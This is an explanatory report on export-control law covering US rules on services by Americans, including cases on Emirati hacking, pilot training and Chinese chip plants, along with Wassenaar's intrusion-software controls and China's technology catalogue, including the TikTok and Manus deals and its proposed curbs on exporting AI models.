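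In January 2016, three managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, moved to an Emirati company that offered higher pay and a larger budget. Their former employer had repeatedly told staff that their work was a defense service and that doing it for the new company would require a separate agreement. The three managers continued the work without one until 2019.

The managers supervised the creation of Karma and Karma 2, systems that could take data from a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Employees used them to get into accounts and devices around the world, including in the United States. In 2017 the FBI warned the phones' manufacturer about the flaw behind Karma 2, so American officials knew about at least part of the operation two years before it ended. The public learned of the programme in January 2019, when Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst who had worked on it, described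 it to Reuters.

In September 2021 the three men entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government would drop the charges against them if they kept to its terms. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, over three years. They had to cooperate with investigators, give up any security clearances and accept a lifetime ban on new US clearances. The agreement also barred them from jobs that involved hacking into computers or providing defense services, and limited their work for certain Emirati organisations. In 2022 the State Department also barred them from ITAR activities for three years.

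The agreement showed that prosecutors would treat managing a hacking team as a defense service, but no judge ruled on that view. The charges also included computer fraud, so the case does not show how the government would treat an American who only gave lawful technical advice. As in the Roth case, the written warnings made it much easier to show that the defendants knew they needed permission.

Section 744.6 had no military-intelligence control when the men did this work. The current control would not cover the same work either, because the United Arab Emirates is not on its list of countries.

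### The Duggan extradition

Daniel Duggan flew for the US Marines for 12 years and moved to Australia in 2002. American prosecutors accuse him of training Chinese military pilots at the Test Flying Academy of South Africa without a licence. Duggan denies the allegations. CBS News' *Former U.S. Marine pilot accused of training Chinese aviators loses extradition appeal* (2026) reports that he allegedly received about nine payments totalling 88,000 Australian dollars, as well as travel that the people involved sometimes called "personal development training".

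The Federal Court of Australia's *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (2026) lists four charges covering November 2009 to November 2012. Two are for violating the Arms Export Control Act, and two are for conspiracy, including one for conspiracy to launder money. Each arms export charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

Duggan's supporters dispute what he taught and whom he taught. In *The Dan Duggan Extradition Case; A Geo-Political Miscarriage of Justice*, Dwyer (2026) argues that the course was for a Chinese civil test-pilot organisation, used 1960s aircraft with the military equipment removed, and drew on widely available aerodynamic theory. If the students were civilians, Duggan would have a serious defence to a charge of military training. The availability of the theory would matter much less, because the ITAR cover training based on public information.

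The other dispute is whether Duggan was a US person. He became an Australian citizen in January 2012 and gave up his US citizenship in the process. Dwyer maintains that this happened before the alleged conduct, and that the United States issued a certificate confirming the loss. But the charges start in 2009, and CBS News reports that the indictment alleges training in 2010 as well as 2012. Losing his citizenship could therefore help his defense for the later conduct, but not for anything he did as an American in 2010.

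No court has ruled on either dispute, because an Australian extradition hearing does not decide guilt. The litigation has mostly concerned dual criminality, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The United States relied on Australian offences that took effect in June 2018, years after the alleged training. Justice James Stellios held in April 2026 that the treaty does not require the conduct to have been an Australian offence at the time. He dismissed Duggan's challenge to the attorney-general's December 2024 decision to surrender him.

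In May 2026 Duggan's family announced an appeal to the Full Federal Court, according to AAP's *Ex top gun pilot continues fight against extradition*. Duggan had been in custody since his arrest on 21 October 2022 and was still facing extradition when Sydney Criminal Lawyers published *Duggan Has Been in Prison for Four Years Without Charge* on 24 November 2026. "Without charge" in the headline refers to Australian charges.

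The Duggan case shows how slowly a state can act against a person whose only alleged export was training. American prosecutors indicted Duggan in 2016, about four years after the last alleged training, and he has spent more than four years in prison without a trial. Meanwhile, the academy could hire pilots from other countries, and British officials warned in 2022 that China had recruited former British military pilots. In 2023 BIS added the academy to the Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods but does not by itself stop an American from teaching there.

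### Americans in Chinese chip plants

BIS's October 2022 chip controls on China also restricted work by US persons. From 12 October, five days after the announcement, they needed a licence to help Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if the equipment was foreign. Many American citizens and green card holders worked in the Chinese industry, often as founders or senior engineers.

BIS did this by using its power to notify US persons that an activity needs a licence, but it addressed the notice to all of them at once. In the rule, BIS said that work at the plants "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. That connection is weak for a factory that makes memory chips for phones. BIS probably relied on it because Congress had not yet widened ECRA beyond weapons and military intelligence.

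The current version covers shipping, delivering or servicing foreign items for use at plants that make advanced chips in Macau, or in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also covers managers who authorise shipments. Many types of chipmaking equipment need a licence even if the person does not know whether the plant makes advanced chips. Shipments of certain advanced tools need a licence regardless of the plant. Clerical work is exempt, and the controls on plants do not cover later steps such as packaging and testing if they do not change a chip's technology level.

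Companies reacted within days. The Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American employees to stop supporting customers in China while it studied the rule. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American suppliers KLA and Lam Research had suspended support at Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, and were withdrawing staff. The *Financial Times* reported that Yangtze Memory had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave.

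The *Journal* also counted at least 43 American citizens among senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The evidence does not support social media claims that all Americans in the industry had resigned overnight. Some moved to other duties, and others changed their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022, but its annual report published in 2025 listed him as Chinese.

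The damage from losing American staff is hard to measure because BIS restricted equipment and spare parts in the same rule. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone by August 2023, so the controls did not stop advanced production in China, although they may have made it slower and more expensive.

BIS later exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in a list of partner countries, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country holds a majority stake. An American engineer at ASML can now service a machine in China without a licence under this rule, though other rules may restrict the machine itself. An American employed by the Chinese plant still needs a licence to do the same job, as do American companies, because the exemption covers only natural persons who work for qualifying employers.

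The exemption makes sense as a way to keep allied companies from avoiding American staff, but it also puts most of the burden on people who work for Chinese companies. They had five days to find out whether they could keep working, and the rule provided no compensation.

### The proposals of July 2024

In July 2024 BIS and the State Department published linked proposals that would have used much more of the authority Congress granted in 2022. BIS wanted to replace the control on military intelligence with controls on three types of help from US persons:

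- Help for military end users, including mercenaries and irregular forces, in arms-embargoed countries and Macau.
- Help with military production, such as developing chips that a foreign army has ordered from an electronics company.
- Help for intelligence end users, civilian as well as military, and for private contractors that perform intelligence work for them.

The intelligence control would have covered 45 countries and territories, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Some of these are American security partners, so BIS proposed to consider applications for them case by case. It would have kept a presumption of denial for China and a policy of denial for Russia.

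BIS also proposed a category of military-support end users, meaning organisations that help make, maintain or repair military items. Exporters would have needed a licence to send them anything on the Commerce Control List. The proposed restriction on services was narrower and covered only those organisations BIS had named on the Entity List, so US persons would not have had to work out for themselves whether a private firm was supporting an army.

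A companion BIS proposal would have required licences for exports to foreign-security end users in arms-embargoed and certain other countries, and for services US persons provide to them. These end users include police forces, prisons and other bodies with powers to detain or monitor people. The State Department proposed to expand the definition of defense services to include assistance that creates, supports or improves foreign military forces or intelligence activities, even if it involves no defense article.

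These examples compare the present rules with the proposals:

| Work by an American | ITAR now | Section 744.6 now | 2024 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking for an Emirati intelligence agency | Licence, in the Justice Department's view | No licence | Licence from State |
| Repairing ordinary trucks for the Chinese army | Generally no licence | No licence | Licence from BIS |
| Office IT support for China's Ministry of State Security | Generally no licence | No licence | Licence from BIS |
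| Servicing foreign equipment as an employee of an advanced Chinese chip plant | Generally no licence | Licence | Licence |

The State Department would have regulated help with spying itself, while BIS would have regulated ordinary computer maintenance for a spy agency. BIS proposed a general order so that a job covered by both sets of rules would need only one approval. For example, an American with State Department approval to fit a foreign thermal camera to a combat vehicle would not have needed a BIS licence as well. BIS's rules could have required an American to get a licence to repair a foreign army's truck, but they would not have covered fighting for that army, which BIS left to other laws.

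BIS had not adopted its proposed changes to section 744.6 by August 2026. The eCFR text that month still contained the old military-intelligence control and was last amended in January 2025. Miller & Chevalier reviewed BIS's rules through mid-2026 and reported no final version. The State Department does not appear to have completed its companion rule, and there is no sign that either department issued a final rule later in 2026. Political priorities may also have changed. Miller & Chevalier note that a July 2026 rule gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment under the EAR.

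### Training a model for an intelligence service

On 13 May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement on AI training. It warned that exporters might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, on behalf of a customer from China or another arms-embargoed country. It gave the same warning about transfers within a country. It also applied section 744.6 to US persons who provide any support, or perform any contract, service or employment, that they know may assist such training.

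In the statement, BIS told engineers, data suppliers and companies that rent out computing power that it regards AI training as support when the existing rule covers the customer or the purpose. The statement added no new prohibition. It does not cover an American who trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese company, however capable the model is, unless the American knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

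In a hypothetical case, an American engineer in Shenzhen downloads an open-weight model. The Intelligence Bureau of the Chinese military's Joint Staff Department, which section 744.22 names as a military-intelligence end user, hires her to fine-tune it, or train it further on selected examples. She uses the bureau's files to make the model sort reports on foreign ships more accurately.

The original weights are public, so neither she nor the bureau needed a licence to download them. But she is a US person, her contract benefits a listed body, and she knows who the customer is. Her work therefore appears to be support under section 744.6, and BIS would review a licence application with a presumption of denial. If the model were specially designed to process intercepted signals, it might be a defense article, in which case she would have to apply to the State Department instead.

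Her best defence would be the "longstanding policy", described by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in a 2024 proposal, that controls on US persons do not apply to activities relating to published items. Fine-tuning a published model is arguably such an activity. The proposal would have written this policy into the definition of support, but BIS did not adopt the proposal. The present section's exclusion for published information is attached to the chip-plant controls and does not mention military intelligence.

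The defence is weak on these facts. The bureau is paying for her skill, and neither its files nor the tuned weights are public. The May 2025 statement also specifically mentions training models for such users. Still, BIS could have explained where work on a published model stops being exempt but did not, and no known court decision has done so. Her defence would be stronger if she released an improved model to everyone and the bureau happened to download it, or if she offered an open tutorial.

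Small changes to the example lead to quite different results:

- If a British colleague did the same work from London, section 744.6 would not apply to him. If he did it on a visit to California, it would, because anyone in the United States is a US person.
- If the customer were the Ministry of State Security, the present military-intelligence control would not apply, although the ministry might use the model for much the same purpose.
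- If the contract named a private company as the customer, the engineer would need a licence only if she knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that the bureau might benefit.

Section 744.22 controls items going to these bodies, and BIS based its June 2026 letter to a model developer on it. The engineer's case differs because the developer of the open-weight model has no account to close and may never learn that she downloaded it. If BIS discovers the contract, it can stop her from doing more work, but the foreign bureau will still have the tuned weights.

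### Detection, replacement and fairness

Violations are hard to detect because a service leaves no shipping record. In the Emirati case, a former employee told reporters about the programme. The Chinese chip companies were easier to observe because their annual reports named executives and often gave their nationality. In a private fine-tuning contract, the only evidence might be a bank transfer, a message or the logs of a rented computer, and investigators would need a reason to look for it. The rule works best on people who value their reputation or want to return to the United States, and on companies with lawyers, such as ASML, which acted before anyone accused it of a violation.

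Dual nationals can be US persons without thinking of themselves as American. Section 744.6 covers anyone who currently holds American citizenship, whereas the deemed export rule depends on a person's most recent citizenship. Someone born in Boston to Chinese parents and raised in Shanghai is covered. Because China does not recognise dual nationality, such a person has a reason to hide the American passport from an employer. Giving up citizenship ends the restriction for someone who lives abroad, but does not excuse earlier conduct. Gericke, for example, was already a former US citizen when he settled his case.

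Companies can avoid the rule more easily than individuals can, because an American company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiary is generally not a US person. The subsidiary can assign the work to non-American staff if no American takes part and no controlled item or technology is involved.

Replacing one American with a foreigner is easy in some jobs and difficult in others. A flying school can recruit pilots from several air forces. A chip plant that loses its supplier's engineers loses people who know its machines in detail. The Bucy report argues that active teaching transfers technology best, which suggests that this loss matters. Fine-tuning methods are public and China has many capable engineers, so stopping one American would usually cause little delay. The control may have more effect when the American has worked inside a leading laboratory and knows unpublished training methods.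 Those methods may themselves be controlled technology.

Allies can close part of the gap with their own laws. Australia passed a law in 2024 that requires many former defence staff, and some other Australians, to get permission before they work for or train certain foreign militaries. A similar rule for AI would have to cover many more employers, since engineers can learn the relevant skills without working for a government.

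The main legal objection to section 744.6 is that "may assist or benefit" is too vague. Read literally, the phrase could cover an accountant who prepares an intelligence officer's tax return. In 2024, BIS acknowledged public requests for clarification and proposed exemptions for administrative services and ordinary transport companies. In clear cases, the government can reasonably answer that the rule applies only to people who act with knowledge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to a ban on knowingly giving training and expert advice to terrorist groups, as it applied to the people who sued. However, that law covers organisations on a published list, so it is easier to follow than a rule that may require an engineer to find out whom a client works for.

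People who lose work have few ways to object. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review, and a presumption of denial leaves little point in applying for a license. Congress took a more predictable approach to former intelligence employees in 2022, when it barred those who had held certain sensitive positions from working for foreign governments for 30 months. It later made the bar permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia. Employees can learn of the restriction before they take the job, but it does not cover engineers who have never worked in intelligence, including most of those who could fine-tune a model for a foreign army.

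## Intrusion software: a definition that caught security researchers

In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement's members, then 41 states, agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. Unlike Section 744.6, which depends mainly on who the customer is, the new entries covered programs based on what they do. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that Britain and France sought the entries after the Arab uprisings of 2011 revealed that Western companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments. The entries also described much of the daily work of security professionals, and the United States took more than eight years to put a revised version into force.

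### What the members controlled

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. The Wassenaar term "intrusion software" covers many exploits and some other malware. The definition, which BIS proposed to copy (Federal Register, 2015), has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that confines a program to one part of a computer. It must also extract data, change data, or divert a program from its "standard execution path" so that the program follows instructions from outside.

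The members did not list intrusion software itself. If they had, a traveller with an infected laptop might have needed a licence, and so might a researcher who sent a virus sample to a colleague. They instead controlled what people use to make and operate it:

- Equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. On the US list, these are ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004.
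- Technology for developing intrusion software (4E001.c), and technology for developing, producing or using the equipment and software above (4E001.a).

The software entry covers the product that a police force or intelligence agency buys, such as a console from which an operator infects a phone and collects its data. The technology entry covers knowledge, so someone could need a licence to explain how to write an exploit, even though she could send the exploit itself without one.

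### A report to a German manufacturer

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in factory controllers made by a German company. She e-mails the company a description of the flaw, a short program that exploits it, and notes on how she got the program past the controllers' defences every time.

BIS explained in 2015 how its proposed rule would treat each of these, and Bratus (2015) reproduced its answers in a comment on the proposal. The researcher could send the description and the program without a licence. Her notes, however, could count as technology for developing intrusion software, because they explain how to make an exploit reliable. If so, she would need a licence to send them unless she understood that they would be made public.

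The company would probably want to keep the notes secret, at least until it had fixed the flaw. Some factory equipment runs for twenty years, and its makers may never be able to fix a flaw fully. The rule therefore burdened a researcher who reported a flaw privately, but not one who posted the whole method online, where attackers could read it.

Bratus argued that even if the company still got the exploit, it would have to work out for itself what the researcher already knew, and it might block only the sample and leave the underlying flaw in place. He pointed to public records of flaws that makers first rated as minor, then as critical after several exchanges with the researcher.

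### The American proposal of May 2015

The proposal BIS published on 20 May 2015 would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions apart from work for the US government. BIS would have looked favourably on exports to some recipients, including American subsidiaries in most countries and the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would have applied a presumption of denial to products that included or supported rootkits, which hide software deep inside a computer, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the maker does not yet know about.

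The agency also wrote that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Security companies routinely do such research, and Bratus did it with foreign graduate students under confidentiality agreements. The fundamental research exclusion would not have covered work he had promised to keep secret, so he might have needed deemed export licences to discuss it with the students.

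A company would have needed a licence to send a controlled tool even to its own office abroad. Bratus quotes an example from Iván Arce, co-founder of a security company, in which a subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. It wants to use a penetration-testing tool, which attacks a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Its American parent has the tool but must wait for a licence to send it, and criminals can use the flaw in the meantime.

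The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). The online docket for the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) shows 264, and the others may have come by e-mail or post. Many commenters argued that the entries covered far more than the drafters had intended, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the technology control could cripple research.

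The definition of intrusion software caused much of the trouble. To prove a flaw is real, a researcher usually makes the vulnerable program open something harmless, such as the Windows calculator. This diverts the program from its standard execution path. If the demonstration also gets past a protective countermeasure, as it often must on a modern computer, it meets the definition just as a program that steals files does. Software that defenders build to study or generate such demonstrations could fall under the software entry. Bratus gave the example of malware sandboxes, in which antivirus companies run captured malware and exchange messages with it to see what it does.

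Some of his other examples are weaker. He listed the free tools Metasploit and Nmap among those that the rule would control, but the EAR generally exclude software that anyone can download. BIS had also said that the proposal did not cover antivirus programs, automatic updaters or the search for flaws. But companies would have had to rely on a long list of questions and answers to learn this, and some of the answers were hard to reconcile. For instance, BIS told researchers that zero-day exploits were not controlled, but it planned to refuse most licences for products that supported them.

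Human rights groups wanted to keep the controls but narrow them. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), a joint comment with EFF, Human Rights Watch and three other organisations, argued that BIS could restrict surveillance products without harming research. The signatories proposed broad permission for non-government users. They also wanted to limit the control on technology for developing intrusion software to transfers to government users or for military or police purposes. Their proposal would have let the Boston researcher send her notes to the German company.

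Most of the harms described in the comments were predictions, because the US rule was not in force. But in September 2015, Hewlett-Packard did withdraw as sponsor of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers won prizes for breaking into phones and the sponsor passed the flaws to the manufacturers. The company cited the difficulty of getting licences in Wassenaar countries in time. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference, told Ars Technica that Hewlett-Packard's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules. This is one company's legal judgement about one contest, but it shows that a cautious firm could stop useful work without an official order.

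### The exclusions of 2017

BIS dropped its proposal instead of rewriting it because commenters objected to the Wassenaar text as well as the American version. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. According to Hinck, the other Wassenaar members did not agree even to narrower language that December. The European Union had put the entries on its own list in 2015, so its members needed a quick solution less than the United States did.

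In December 2017 the members agreed to three main changes:

- The software and equipment entries now cover "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of operating or communicating with it. A sandbox that merely exchanges messages with captured malware has a better claim to be outside this wording.
- The software entry excludes programs that only provide updates authorised by the owner or administrator of a system.
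- The technology entries exclude "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The disclosure exclusion lets the Boston researcher send her notes to the German company, whether or not anyone will publish them. The exclusion does not cover a private discussion of the same method with a German academic who has no part in the fix.

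Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the US delegation, wrote in The Hill that the group had changed the language to prevent unintended consequences, especially for internet defences. Virus Bulletin welcomed the result in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). It had worried that the old wording would keep defenders from sharing the tools that control botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Hinck was more cautious because the members had kept the broad definition of intrusion software.

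### License Exception ACE

BIS adopted the revised entries in October 2021, and they took effect on 7 March 2022, according to International Trade Insights. It also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which it amended in May 2022, as KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports. The Commerce Department said the rule would "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices", according to the law-firm alert *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

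Under the 2021 text, an American company that wanted to send a controlled intrusion tool abroad could use ACE as follows:

| Recipient | Could the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country such as Iran | No |
| Government body in China | No, even for repairing a flaw |
| Government body in Israel or Taiwan | Mostly no, but the national incident-response team could receive tools for its work |
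| Private organisation in China | Only for disclosure or incident response, or if it was a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary |
| Company or government body in Germany | Yes |

An exporter could not use ACE for any recipient if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use the item to affect information or computers without the permission of the system's owner, operator or administrator. On a literal reading, this applied even to a friendly police force that wanted to break into a suspect's phone. The seller would have to apply for a licence, so BIS could review the kind of sale that had worried Britain and France in 2013.

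The Bureau of Industry and Security defined government end users broadly, to include government-run research institutes, makers of military goods, and anyone acting for a government. Its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) give the example of an American who trains the security staff of a business partner in a country of national security concern. He could share controlled tools and technology with the partner's incident-response staff under licence exception ACE, but he would need a licence if local officials or their technical consultants joined the session.

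The rules for government bodies also differ between tools and explanations. The exclusion for technology applies to every kind of recipient, but ACE has no equally broad exception for tools. An American company would therefore need no licence under these entries to explain an exploit to China's national incident-response team to help it fix a flaw, but it would need one to send the team the software that delivers the exploit.

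ACE resolved most of Bratus's problem with graduate students. It generally allowed a Chinese student in the United States to receive controlled technology, unless the student was acting for a government, but it did not allow an Iranian student to receive it.

A security tester could also run her tools on a US server to attack a foreign client's network with the client's permission. BIS did not consider this an export, because the client did not receive the software. The agency overstated the point when it added that the EAR "do not control services", since section 744.6 controls some services by US persons.

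BIS expected the rule to add only 170 licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. That estimate allowed about half an hour per form and left out the time companies would spend deciding whether they needed a licence. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that few exporters would benefit from ACE because it depended so heavily on the facts of each transaction. This may be too pessimistic for sales to allied countries, but an exporter to China would have to examine each customer's ownership, job and plans. Many commercial testing products avoided the new entries because their encryption kept them under the older encryption controls.

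### Knowledge that attackers and defenders share

The negotiators found no technical description that separated attack from defence, and probably none exists. Someone can use the same code to show a manufacturer that a flaw is serious or to steal a customer's data. The negotiators made the rule workable by asking who would receive the information and why, and BIS added the question of whether the system's owner had agreed. These tests match the difference between a penetration tester and a criminal hacker. But officials cannot apply them by examining a file, so they depend on exporters to know their customers and report honestly.

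Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. An American who properly discloses a flaw to a Chinese company may therefore also be informing the Chinese government. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring a licence for such reports, but flaws in Chinese products, including those Americans use, would then take longer to fix. The exclusion rests on the judgment that fixing flaws matters more than keeping some useful information from potential attackers.

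Security defenders raised a related objection to the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, which they also used to find and fix flaws. AI models make the wording harder to apply. A general-purpose model may be able to write exploits even though nobody "specially designed" it to generate intrusion software, so it would probably fall outside the software entry. A developer who trained a model specifically for that task would find it harder to argue that the entry doesn't cover it.

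## China's controls on algorithms and technology exports

Like the Wassenaar members, China controls some software based on what it does, but its best-known cases concern the sale of companies. In 2020 it restricted exports of the kind of algorithm TikTok uses, while the United States was pressing the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it. In 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. It then proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the most advanced AI models.

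### The catalogue

China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology publish a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025), the catalogue first appeared in 2001 and was revised in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract.

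The catalogue lists know-how by industry. China has separate lists for dual-use items, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the catalogue also covers technologies controlled for reasons such as public interest and environmental protection. The July 2025 revision removed one of the traditional Chinese building techniques in the catalogue and added methods of making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, takes the battery entries as a sign that China is confident of its lead in that field.

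US licence requirements depend largely on the destination, but a Chinese exporter of a restricted technology needs a licence whatever the destination. The catalogue does not state how officials decide which exporters to approve. Under the 2001 regulations on technology trade, the exporter needs approval before it negotiates the substance of a deal and a licence after it signs the contract. Officials can therefore stop a sale before the parties agree on a price.

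The same regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or cooperation. Beijing Review's *Relaxing control over technology exports* lists patent licences, trade secrets and technical services among the forms of transfer. Letting a foreign company use a technology may therefore count as an export even if the owner retains ownership. On the face of this definition, a company does not export technology by explaining it to a foreign engineer in Shanghai, although an American company that did the same in Ohio could have made a deemed export.

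### TikTok's algorithm becomes a controlled technology

In August 2020 the Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business. Microsoft and Oracle were among the bidders. On 28 August the two Chinese ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in 12 years. According to the law firm White & Case (2020), a key addition was a restriction on technologies based on data analysis for "personalized information recommendation services".

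Jing, Li and colleagues, also lawyers, count 53 items affected by the revision, including 23 new restricted ones, and point out that the recommendation technology was added to an existing item on information processing. CSET (2020) notes that the list named neither TikTok nor ByteDance, but that the state news agency Xinhua linked two of the additions to the app. The day after the revision, Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing. Gulf News reported that he said ByteDance "should go through the licensing procedures" if it planned to export the technologies. The wider revision had probably been in preparation for some time, but its timing and Xinhua's coverage suggest that officials had TikTok in mind.

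TikTok's recommendation system uses what people have watched to predict what they will watch next. The new entry covered the technology for providing such a service, with no performance threshold, but did not stop Americans from using the app. A buyer would need source code and help from ByteDance's engineers to run and improve the system independently, and supplying either from China would be an export. CEP Magazine (2020) reported that a review would take at least 30 days, while the bidders faced an American deadline only weeks away.

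The 2020 sale never happened. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. The law was also meant to stop ByteDance and the new owner from cooperating on the recommendation algorithm. But a Chinese rule required ByteDance to get a licence before handing the algorithm over, so it could satisfy both governments only if Beijing agreed to the transfer or the buyer did without ByteDance's technology.

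### What the joint venture received

ByteDance and its new partners closed a deal by 22 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). They created a company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9% and is the largest single shareholder, although American investors together hold a majority. *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the American and Chinese governments approved the deal.

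TikTok announced three terms that concern the algorithm:

- Oracle's American cloud holds the recommendation system for US users.
- The joint venture retrains, tests and updates the system on US users' data.
- The joint venture reviews the app's source code with Oracle's help.

The January announcement left the algorithm's ownership unclear, as the consultancy Trivium China (2026) pointed out. Trivium cites a December memo in which TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, reportedly told staff that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the joint venture for a fee. Later press reports repeated this, but the parties do not appear to have published the licence. The Chinese government does not appear to have published an export licence either, so the evidence of its approval also comes mostly from the press.

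If the memo is accurate, retraining gives the joint venture less independence than it might seem to, because new data change how the system ranks videos but the underlying design still belongs to ByteDance. TechInformed reports that members of Congress questioned whether the arrangements for the algorithm met the 2024 law's separation requirements. Fortune (2026) observes that the deal looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

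Beijing had influence over the deal because ByteDance has its headquarters and much of its staff and business in China and could not safely sign without permission. Beijing could not have used the catalogue to inspect Oracle's servers or find out whether someone there had copied the code. The result suited both governments to some extent, because ByteDance apparently kept the technology, while an American company got custody of the copy that serves Americans.

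### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its developers started in China, and the company moved to Singapore in July 2025. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that its annual recurring revenue had reached $100 million by the end of the year. In December, Meta announced it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and began adding the company's technology to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

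The following month, China's Commerce Ministry said it would check whether the purchase complied with laws on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. The export argument was that people in China had developed the technology, so moving it to Singapore could itself have been an export, even if the same people still owned it. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which cites Reuters, officials investigated Manus and several other Chinese AI start-ups for possible export control violations.

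On 27 April 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on a different legal basis. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced that its office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. The one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, says in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the office acted under security review rules that took effect in 2021, and believes this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign takeover in China's AI sector.

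A security review let officials block the purchase of Manus without proving that an export had occurred. To enforce the catalogue, they would have had to identify a listed technology that had left China without a licence, and they have not published any such finding about Manus. The review also let them treat a company in Singapore as sufficiently Chinese to review, which may worry founders who moved abroad partly to attract American investors.

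Quartz (2026) reported that the order came after Meta had paid and Manus's staff had joined its workforce, so it was unclear how the parties would unwind the deal. Meta could return the company and recover its money, but its engineers would still know what they had learned from Manus's staff. This supports the Bucy report's view that releasing know-how is irreversible.

Chinese officials can intervene earlier in future deals. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies told the AI companies Moonshot and Stepfun to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits. Takeovers are much easier to police than copying because they require owners to sign, banks to move money and usually a public announcement, while someone copying a file may need nobody's consent. The government has the most influence when founders, investors or important staff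 still have homes and businesses in China.

It could also pressure those people directly. Rallies' *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Acquisition Citing Security Concerns* reports that China barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country in March. The NDRC's statement does not mention this, and the government does not appear to have announced a general travel limit for AI staff.

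### The draft entries for AI models

In July 2026 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. On 16 October the two ministries publicly proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

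The law firm Akin summarises the proposed thresholds in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026). A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that met any of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, roughly the number of learned values in its weights.
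- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models above the parameter threshold. A developer can work out the first two figures before signing a contract. The ranking is less predictable, because a rival's release could push a model out of the top ten while its developer is still negotiating.

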